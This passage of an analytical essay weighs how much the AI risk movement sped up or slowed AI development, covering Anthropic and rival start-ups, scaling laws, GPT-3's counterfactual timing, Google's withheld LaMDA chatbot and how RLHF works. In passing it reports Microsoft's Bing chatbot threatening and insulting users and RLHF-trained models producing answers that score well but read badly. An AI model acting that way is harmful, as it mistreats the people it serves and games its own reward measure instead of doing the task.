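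Anthropic could hardly have caused the boom that followed ChatGPT, because it had no public product until March 2023. But it may have affected when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's leaders reportedly hurried the release partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which Anthropic had held back from release. OpenAI also lost some of its most experienced people in the departures of 2020 and 2021, so Anthropic may at first have slowed its rival down.

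The competition became more obvious from 2023. That spring Anthropic told investors it needed $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best available. In July its chatbot Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 it released a model that many programmers preferred, and that October it became the first large developer to offer one that could operate a computer by itself. Its rivals soon matched these products, which suggests that Anthropic sped up the arrival of each feature by months at most. The larger effect was probably on spending. Amazon had no leading model of its own, and backing Anthropic let it compete with Microsoft and Google. Without Anthropic it would have looked for another partner, but the alternatives were weaker.

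### Start-ups without the worry

Talented researchers could raise large sums without the movement's help, as Cohere, Character.AI and Mistral show. Their founders left the big AI labs for reasons that had little or nothing to do with fear of catastrophe.

| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Early investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Mostly Google | About $170 million by February 2022 |
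| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | About $190 million by March 2023 |
| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | €105 million in June 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | $704 million by April 2022 |

Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer as an intern at Google, co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, started Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. Mistral's founders wanted to create a European developer whose models anyone could download. Schmidt invested in both Mistral and Anthropic, so at least one of Anthropic's early backers was willing to fund an AI company without the safety mission.

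Ordinary investors were willing to fund a language model start-up before ChatGPT, but Cohere had raised only about a quarter as much as Anthropic by the spring of 2022. None of the three companies has trained the most capable model of its time. They are good evidence that start-ups would have existed without worry about AI risk, but weaker evidence that one would have become a frontier lab.

Cohere, Mistral and Character.AI also developed in a field that the movement had already influenced. Gomez and his colleagues started Cohere in the year OpenAI announced GPT-2, and their investors had seen GPT-3 before putting in large sums. Mistral raised its money seven months after ChatGPT appeared, and one of its founders had worked at DeepMind. Character.AI shows the least influence of the three, because its founders had been building chatbots inside Google and left out of impatience. But most of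 its money arrived after investors had seen from ChatGPT how popular a chatbot could be.

Vicarious, founded in California in 2010 to build general AI, gives some idea of what a company could raise on ambition alone. Its investors included Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, although Thiel, Moskovitz and Musk also put money in. In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought it might belong in the same class as OpenAI and DeepMind, but it never produced anything comparable and ended up working on robots. Rich people would fund an attempt at AGI that had little prospect of a product, but their money didn't guarantee a competitive laboratory.

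Anthropic is less likely than OpenAI to have been founded in either counterfactual, because it needed both OpenAI and investors who shared its founders' worries. It has perhaps a one in four chance of appearing in recognisable form in the narrow counterfactual, and less than one in ten in the broad one. Some of the same researchers would probably have left their employers anyway, since people often start companies because they distrust a chief executive or want to be in charge. Before ChatGPT, they would have raised perhaps a quarter of the money Anthropic did. After it, investors would have given them as much as they could spend, but it isn't clear who would have released ChatGPT in either counterfactual, or when.

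## Would someone else have scaled up language models?

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By early 2020, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had each trained a language model several times larger than any OpenAI had published. Most progress towards general AI since 2018 has come from language models, so the movement's effect on the pace of that progress depends largely on how soon one of these companies would have built something like GPT-3 without OpenAI's example.

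### What existed outside OpenAI

A language model estimates which word or word fragment comes next in a text, or which one is missing. Developers can train it on almost any writing without adding labels, because the text itself contains the right answers.

The transformer, which eight Google researchers designed for translation in 2017, made this training much faster. Its central operation is called attention. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

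attention = softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. In "The cup fell off the table but it didn't break", a trained network can give "cup" a large weight when it processes "it". The calculation consists almost entirely of multiplying tables, which suits GPUs. The Google team trained its largest version in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

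Other developers soon built language models on the same design:

| Date | Model | Lab | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer (largest version) | Google | 0.2 billion |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.12 billion |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
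| January 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

The companies other than OpenAI had ordinary reasons for building these models. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019. Nvidia sells chips, and Megatron showed customers how to train one model on 512 of them at once. Microsoft used Turing-NLG to demonstrate its new software for training large models.

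Google also reduced the computation that very large networks need by using only a small part of the network for each word. In January 2017 a team that included Noam Shazeer, Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean described a network of this kind with up to 137 billion parameters. A translation network with 600 billion followed in June 2020, too soon after GPT-3 to be a response to it. Parameter counts for such networks aren't comparable with GPT-3's, because GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every word. But some people at Google clearly wanted to build big networks before OpenAI had published any language model.

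Researchers at Baidu had even measured how much scaling helps. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of the same data, roughly doubling the amount each time. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

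error = α × mᵝ

Here m is the amount of training data, α depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative number that determines how steeply the error falls. For translation β was −0.128, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 8.5%. Earlier theories had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, which would mean a cut of about 29% or 50%. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

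The Baidu team concluded that collecting more data and buying more computing is a less risky way to improve a product than searching for a better design, which often depends on an unpredictable flash of insight. Two members of the team, Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, later moved to Google and worked on T5. Narang was then one of the lead authors on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. So Google had its own source of expertise in scaling through people who had worked on it at Baidu, a Chinese search company.

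### What OpenAI did differently

OpenAI's early language models were mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who didn't need a safety argument to try them. They trained GPT-1 to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further for each task they tested. GPT-2 learned from eight million web pages and could attempt some tasks, such as summarising an article, without further training. GPT-3 could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request.

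Before building GPT-3 at full size, OpenAI measured what a larger model was likely to gain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better, and found that it followed a power law in the compute used:

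loss ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁵

Ten times as much compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers hardly mattered. The team also worked out that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind corrected this rule in 2022, but at the time it was a good reason to build a much larger model straight away.

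The Baidu team had already found the general pattern, so OpenAI mostly extended it to transformers and acted on it. Acting on it still took some faith, because GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any model in the study. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, quotes Altman saying that OpenAI's founders believed deep learning gets better with scale, and that it took an almost "religious" level of belief to think this wouldn't stop. Success made later decisions easier. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Forecasts like this make paying for a huge training run less of a gamble.

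Dario Amodei pushed hardest for a very large training run. His belief in scaling went back at least to his work on speech recognition at Baidu, where the error rate of his team's models had also fallen along a power law as the training data grew. According to *What just happened?*, he argued for scaling in a long internal document around 2018, calling the idea the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips.

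Amodei justified this partly as safety research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on", meaning one capable enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. His colleague Geoffrey Irving, who also worked on safety, recalled that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided, "let's just make the language models stronger". But *What just happened?* also reports that Paul Christiano, another leading safety researcher at OpenAI, opposed the strategy, and that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

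Amodei's belief that scaling would work therefore didn't come from the AI risk movement, though some of his reasons for scaling quickly did. The movement also had a small financial connection to the research. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which tried to explain why the laws hold, acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for Jared Kaplan. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the OpenAI study of those laws, published a year earlier.

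If Amodei had never joined OpenAI, Radford and Sutskever would still have wanted a larger GPT-2. They might have built one with 20 or 50 billion parameters first and reached GPT-3's size perhaps six months or a year later.

### Did rivals have everything except the belief?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI research, argued in 2020 that OpenAI's rivals could have built GPT-3 but didn't believe in it. According to his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

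The scaling hypothesis is that scaling up simple neural networks is enough to produce broad, general abilities. Branwen thought Google's researchers were too practical to spend millions on such an idea unless it might improve something like Google Translate. DeepMind believed in a weaker version, in which large networks would matter but researchers would first have to invent the parts of a mind one by one. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, so it couldn't win by copying that approach and had little to lose by betting on scale.

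The costs support Branwen's argument that rivals could have afforded GPT-3. He estimates that training it cost around $5 million. It took only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind had published nearly three years earlier, in 2017, and about ten times as much as T5.

Stopping at 17 billion parameters was also defensible. Even Branwen, who already took scaling seriously, had suspected from the results of Megatron, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG that the gains were tailing off, and that it might be hard to justify going beyond 100 billion parameters. Before GPT-3 showed that the gains continued, a manager at Google could sensibly have turned down a much larger model based on the same results.

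Even then, many researchers weren't impressed. Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that a common first reaction to the paper was to call it "A Disappointing Paper". Opinion changed over the next six months as people saw what others did with the model through OpenAI's limited public access. By 26 October 2020, five months after the paper appeared, he could find no new model of the same type that exceeded even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters.

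But published models are a poor guide to what companies are doing in private. DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in November and December 2020, just after Branwen made that count, but didn't publish it until December 2021. Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models larger than GPT-3 in April and May 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia announced one with 530 billion parameters that October.

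Branwen was wrong to think it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start a race. By May 2022 he was writing that several had built their own versions, that Facebook was giving one away, and that both DeepMind and Google's researchers were making scaling a priority. Rivals had changed their minds within two years, which suggests they were less stubborn than he had thought. But they did so after seeing GPT-3, so their speed doesn't show how soon one of them would have scaled up language models without that example.

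*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Gopher's builders had that advantage, but a company trying to build the first such model wouldn't have.

### How DeepMind came to build a language model

DeepMind learned about scaling partly by hiring someone from OpenAI. Its leaders had looked down on OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", a phrase *Book review* quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Hassabis also thought language had limited value to a program with no experience of the world.

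Mallaby (2026) writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he told them they had to do better. He also argued that people who write have experience of the world, and that their writing conveys much of it. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher.

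This is one of the clearer cases of the movement spreading the idea of scaling. Irving, a safety researcher, brought the idea from a company that might not have existed without the movement to another with ties to the movement. *What just happened?* also describes a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike, a member of DeepMind's safety team, predicted AGI in about six years for similar reasons. Its author recalls that almost nobody else at DeepMind except Shane Legg was sympathetic. People who worried about AGI had usually thought about how it might arrive, so they were more ready than most to take a large language model seriously.

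Without Irving, DeepMind would have started later, but probably only by months. GPT-3 came out the same year, and a company that described itself as building AGI could hardly have ignored it. Without OpenAI, DeepMind would have had neither Irving's warning nor GPT-3. Google's own researchers would then have been more likely to move first, as several of them already wanted larger language models for their own reasons.

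Hao goes much further in her book *Empire of AI*, arguing that only OpenAI, with its billionaire founders, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, could have produced huge models and the race to build them. *What just happened?* rejects this claim, arguing that she gives too little weight to falling hardware costs.

Falling costs make a very long delay hard to believe. If price-performance had kept improving at its pre-2021 rate, the $5 million of computing behind GPT-3 would have cost about $2 million three years later. If better methods had also kept cutting the compute needed threefold a year, the cost would have fallen below $100,000, which a university laboratory could pay. Some of those methods came out of the race to scale up, so the figure in a world without OpenAI would lie between the two. Even $2 million is low enough for dozens of companies to try it without a grand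 theory of intelligence.

A low price doesn't guarantee that anyone will try, though. Any large technology company could have afforded to try something like AlexNet years earlier. But neural networks had few successes before 2012, whereas by 2020 developers had a series of transformers that improved as they grew, as well as search and translation products that could use them.

### How far ahead was GPT-3?

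One way to estimate OpenAI's lead is to see when ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's results. The Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles from the 1980s, is useful for this because researchers tested language models on it for many years. They report perplexity, which is in effect the number of equally likely words the model is guessing between. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8, and GPT-3 lowered it to 20.5.

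The method is to plot the best score at each date, fit a trend to the results before GPT-3, and extend it until it reaches GPT-3's score. The trend reaches that score one or two years after GPT-3 did, so by this measure OpenAI sped up progress that would have happened anyway.

Trends in training compute support a similar conclusion. MacKenzie cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. If Google had increased T5's compute at that rate from October 2019, it would have reached GPT-3's level of compute between March and June 2021, about a year after OpenAI did.

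Both calculations are weaker because their trends include OpenAI's own work. GPT-2 is one of the points on the perplexity chart, and Nvidia modelled Megatron on it. A trend also continues only if somebody keeps building better models. Go programs improved steadily for some years in the 2000s, then stalled well short of the best players until DeepMind and others started using neural networks. The language trend could have stalled too if nobody had wanted to pay for a model ten times larger than Turing-NLG.

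Perplexity may also be the wrong measure. Branwen points out that scores such as GPT-3's Penn Treebank result gave no reason to expect that it could learn a task from a few examples, and we can't tell from a lead of one or two years in perplexity how many years that ability would have taken to appear by another route. Perplexity does track some kinds of quality. When Google's researchers compared versions of Meena, people's ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. Some skills, such as arithmetic, improve much more abruptly, though.

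The estimate of a one-to-two-year delay is therefore better treated as a lower limit than as a central estimate, because it assumes that other companies would have kept scaling at the usual rate with no leader to copy. If they had lost confidence in scaling along the way, the delay would have been longer.

### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Google held back

A powerful language model doesn't become a popular product by itself. GPT-3 was two and a half years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By then Google had been testing its own chatbot for years.

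Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started that chatbot as a side project around 2018, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The project became Meena, which Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations and described in a January 2020 paper. Shazeer then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. The published version had 137 billion parameters.

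De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to let outside researchers use the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant and put a demonstration online. Google ran experiments with LaMDA inside Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month, but refused to make the chatbot public. Executives said at least once that it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had caused controversy inside the company by concluding that LaMDA was sentient.

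This caution had little to do with the AI risk movement. Google had adopted its AI principles in 2018, after its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Executives were also worried about bias, and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into praising Hitler in 2016. They had to protect search advertising too, which produced most of the company's $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that invents facts can embarrass a search company more than a start-up. All these reasons would have applied equally in either counterfactual.

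ChatGPT changed Google's position almost at once. O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, quotes Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, saying in November 2022 that it wouldn't be "responsible for us to be the people driving that", by which he meant giving the public uncontrolled access. Four weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response, announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Google's own researchers had been requesting such a release for about three years.

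Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* reports that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, is convinced Google would have kept the chatbot to itself if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. Nemade left the project in 2020, so he didn't see the later decisions, and he may be biased because his product never came out. But Google's record up to November 2022 supports him. The company did offer a limited trial of LaMDA in August 2022, which suggests it was slowly becoming less strict.

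Google's reluctance mattered less because its researchers could leave. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but didn't promise a public release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI that November. Shazeer later said "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT, they opened their service to the public, with chatbots that played famous people and fictional characters.

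Their departure from Google is good evidence that no company could have kept chatbots from the public for long. De Freitas had begun his project before OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the pair were frustrated with Google, so they might well have left even if OpenAI hadn't existed. They would have found it harder to raise money, though, because investors wouldn't have seen GPT-3.

But releasing a chatbot wasn't enough to start a boom. Character.AI found users in its first months but didn't alarm Google. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 to little excitement. That November it released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took the demo down within three days because people complained that it made things up.

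ChatGPT did better partly because OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, which uses people's ratings to teach a model to give answers they like. It was also free and easy to use, and it would help with almost anything. Nobody seems to have expected the response. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen calls it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and says such moments are impossible to predict. In May 2022 he had forecast that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their best models. He now considers that forecast his most important mistake, but he also thinks the breakthrough might not have come until GPT-4 or even Anthropic's Claude 3, released in March 2024.

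If OpenAI had existed but had put off ChatGPT, something else would probably have caught the public's attention within a year. Anthropic had a chatbot ready, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Without OpenAI, the delay would have been much longer, because several of the most likely substitutes depended on it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's models. Microsoft might have built a chatbot from its own Turing models, since it sold office software and had less to lose in search than Google, but it might have been wary after its Tay chatbot posted offensive tweets in 2016.

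### How long would the world have waited?

Without OpenAI, a model comparable to GPT-3 would probably have appeared one to three years later, most likely around the first half of 2022. For the delay to be less than a year, Google or Microsoft would have had to keep increasing its spending at the usual rate despite results that seemed to be tailing off. For it to be more than three years, every large company would have had to ignore a cheap experiment, even though Google employed people who had measured the benefits of scaling and were eager to build bigger models.

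The expected delay is shorter in the narrow counterfactual, where a laboratory much like OpenAI has a slightly better than even chance of existing. Such a laboratory might have lacked Amodei and some of his colleagues, which could have delayed it by six months or a year. Averaging over the cases with and without such a laboratory gives an expected delay of a little over a year. In the broad counterfactual, where the laboratory has only a one in five chance of existing, the expected delay is closer to two years.

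Without OpenAI, the estimated delay for a chatbot that reached a mass audience is also one to three years, which puts it between late 2023 and late 2025, but this estimate is less certain. The two delays mostly overlap, so adding them would count the same time twice. Google had the first version of its chatbot three years before it released one, and a world that reached GPT-3's level in 2022 could still have had a popular chatbot by 2024 if someone had been willing to release it. The first to do so would most likely have been a start-up founded by former Google employees, with Google following a few months after the start-up's first success. On average, the public release comes about a year later in the narrow counterfactual and one and a half to two years later in the broad one.

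## Did safety research and caution speed up commercial models or slow them?

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that later made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to. RLHF is the clearest case of the movement's research ending up in a commercial product. But worry about AI also led OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold some models from the public for months.

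### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model continues the text it is given, even when its user wants something else. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments of the same sort. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained with RLHF, wrote the story.

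OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this training. They first wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 requests, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data built up quickly.

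A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the prediction:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two.

Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 or so requests while a reinforcement learning procedure adjusted its parameters to raise the scores. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so too much of this training can produce answers that score well but read badly. OpenAI therefore included a penalty:

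reward = score − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to its answer, p₀ is the probability the supervised version would have assigned to it, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts from the supervised version, which imitated people.

### From backflips to assistants

OpenAI and DeepMind first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, although a formula for a good backflip would have been hard to write. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did in training.

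"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" justified the work partly by the danger that an AI's objectives might not match human values, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Shane Legg of DeepMind were among its six authors.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano explains that he wanted to get RLHF working so that people could move on to harder methods, in which AI systems help people judge an AI's behaviour. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford tried RLHF on a language model, but the prototype used an LSTM and didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start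 of 2021, before the InstructGPT paper came out.

At DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that the company described in September 2022. People compared Sparrow's answers and tried to make it break a list of rules, and the researchers trained it on these preferences and on judgements of whether it had broken a rule. Anthropic's first paper, from December 2021, discussed how to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless, and in April 2022 the company described an assistant it had trained with RLHF. All three laboratories with ties to the movement therefore had RLHF chatbots or assistants before ChatGPT came out.

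### What InstructGPT beat

The best-known result from Ouyang and colleagues is that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, cites this as evidence that supervised training couldn't have replaced RLHF. He mistakenly adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. It was the original GPT-3, with no extra training in following instructions. The result shows that a small model with such training can beat one a hundred times larger without it, but it provides little evidence about which kind of training is best.

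Comparing models of the same size is more informative. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of older language tests that Google had rewritten as instructions, and on a similar collection called T0. Contractors compared the answers of the largest InstructGPT with those of five other versions of GPT-3, all with 175 billion parameters:

| InstructGPT compared with | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
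|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 85% |
| Original GPT-3, with worked examples in the request | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79% |

RLHF clearly beat imitation alone. But the supervised version had learned from only about 13,000 requests, and a company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the money on more and better examples. Ngo also passes on an objection from the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, who suspects that InstructGPT had learned the tastes of the people who judged it. OpenAI checked this with a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. But both groups came from the same hiring firms, so their tastes may have been similar.

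RLHF also took little computing. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3's original training had needed. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues presented the project as alignment research, meaning research on getting AI to do what people intend. They also made a commercial argument for such work, concluding that it was a better investment for OpenAI's customers than training larger models.

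### How much did it matter to ChatGPT?

Christiano thinks RLHF did little to speed up AI. In his view, ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues. He thinks it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also argues that safety researchers are a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it, so they probably account for little of its progress. His "wild" guess is that his own work on RLHF and language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

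Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's success was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. His claim about RLHF is too strong, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a newer and considerably more capable model. The investment estimate is easier to accept, because Habryka was counting AI investment very broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Once this was clear, Christiano said he would probably agree to an increase of 2% to 5%. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

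Two OpenAI models provide a rough test of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI was offering text-davinci-002 to developers by the spring of 2022, and it released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT. According to comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI trained the earlier model to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and the later one with full RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. OpenAI may also have used better data for the later model, in which case RLHF explains even less of the difference. But the earlier model had also learned from human ratings, so it isn't a good example of what a company would have built without research on human feedback.

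Habryka and Ngo both argue that the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which threatened and insulted some of its users, shows what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft didn't use RLHF rests on a guess by Gwern Branwen, as Habryka acknowledged. The Bing chatbot also repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

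Another participant suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones. If so, tests of average quality understate its commercial value. RLHF may have mattered most by making companies as cautious as Google less nervous about releasing a chatbot.

### Alignment research at three laboratories

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers' contributions to AI progress at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic went well beyond RLHF. He thinks these contributions were so large that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

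Ngo describes a 2021 OpenAI project called WebGPT, which let language models look things up online. John Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, explained it partly as alignment work, since a model that can check facts might be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Schulman's team went on to build ChatGPT, which a team member described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The team apparently reused much of the WebGPT code.

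Demis Hassabis of DeepMind expected the company's chatbot Sparrow to fail because its training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), seemed too easy. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". In its first paper, Anthropic called for researchers to "tackle alignment directly", but Ngo points out that there was hardly any assistant to align until Anthropic built one.

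These examples show that people who worried about AI did important work on chatbots. They are weaker evidence that the work would otherwise have come much later. Ngo himself writes that the RLHF papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person would have done just to make AI more capable. If that is true, people with purely commercial motives had good reason to do the same work, though perhaps not as early.

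Part of Ngo's case concerns the push to build GPT-3, and the estimated delay of one to three years for such a model already accounts for that push. Christiano agrees that this is a more serious complaint than the one about RLHF. He told Habryka that the best argument against people like himself was that they had helped to train large language models.

### Who else was close?

To show that the AI risk movement made little difference, someone would have to show that people outside it would have done the same work. The claim that Anthropic or DeepMind would have developed RLHF instead is therefore no defence of OpenAI's safety team, because safety researchers at those labs were part of the movement too. Ngo makes a similar point about the launch of ChatGPT, since the rivals most likely to have launched a chatbot first also employed people who said they were working on alignment.

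Researchers outside the AI risk movement had been working on human feedback for years before 2017. That year, Christiano and colleagues published an algorithm that they say follows the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and they cite similar work going back to 2011. The earlier programs dealt with much simpler tasks and relied on features that people had chosen by hand. The 2017 paper added a way to make the approach work with deep networks. Ouyang and colleagues list other groups that used human feedback for dialogue, translation and story writing between 2016 and 2020.

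Google published FLAN in 2021, using supervised training alone to teach a model to follow instructions. It did badly in OpenAI's comparison. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the older tests FLAN was trained on consisted largely of tasks a computer can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Any company with customers could have noticed this and paid people to write more suitable examples.

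LaMDA came closer to RLHF. Google paid people to rate the chatbot's replies for how sensible, specific, interesting and safe they were, and trained the model to predict the ratings. LaMDA then generated several replies at a time, discarded any with a low safety score and showed the user the highest-rated one left. So Google had something very like a reward model, but used it to choose between replies instead of for reinforcement learning. This takes more computation per reply, but gives some of the same benefit.

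Without the movement's researchers, a company with a model as good as GPT-3.5 could have started with supervised training and a filter like LaMDA's. Somebody would probably have added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) within a year or so of trying to sell a chatbot, since it cost so little. Until then, chatbots would have been somewhat worse, and nervous companies would have been slower to release them. A reasonable guess is that RLHF research brought a popular chatbot forward by zero to six months, with an average of about three.

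RLHF may also have helped later models. Christiano recalls that Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for working with language models, and since 2024 developers have relied on reinforcement learning to teach such models to reason. But that was seven years after the 2017 paper, so other researchers would have had plenty of time to develop the same tools.

### Models that the laboratories held back

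OpenAI and Anthropic delayed at least three releases for reasons that included safety:

| Model | Ready | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| Claude (first version) | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | About 11 months |

OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and watched for misuse. This hardly slowed research. Nvidia had described a model more than five times larger by August 2019, and two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 that month. OpenAI could meanwhile work on GPT-3. The delay may even have drawn attention to language models, because newspapers eagerly covered the story of an AI said to be too dangerous to release.

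OpenAI spent the seven months before GPT-4's release testing it, asking outside experts to look for dangerous uses, and training it further with RLHF. An ordinary software company would have done some of this too, because a model that misbehaves is hard to sell. Extra caution perhaps accounted for three or four of the seven months. OpenAI's own researchers could use GPT-4 throughout, so the delay mainly affected customers and the competitors who didn't yet know how good it was.

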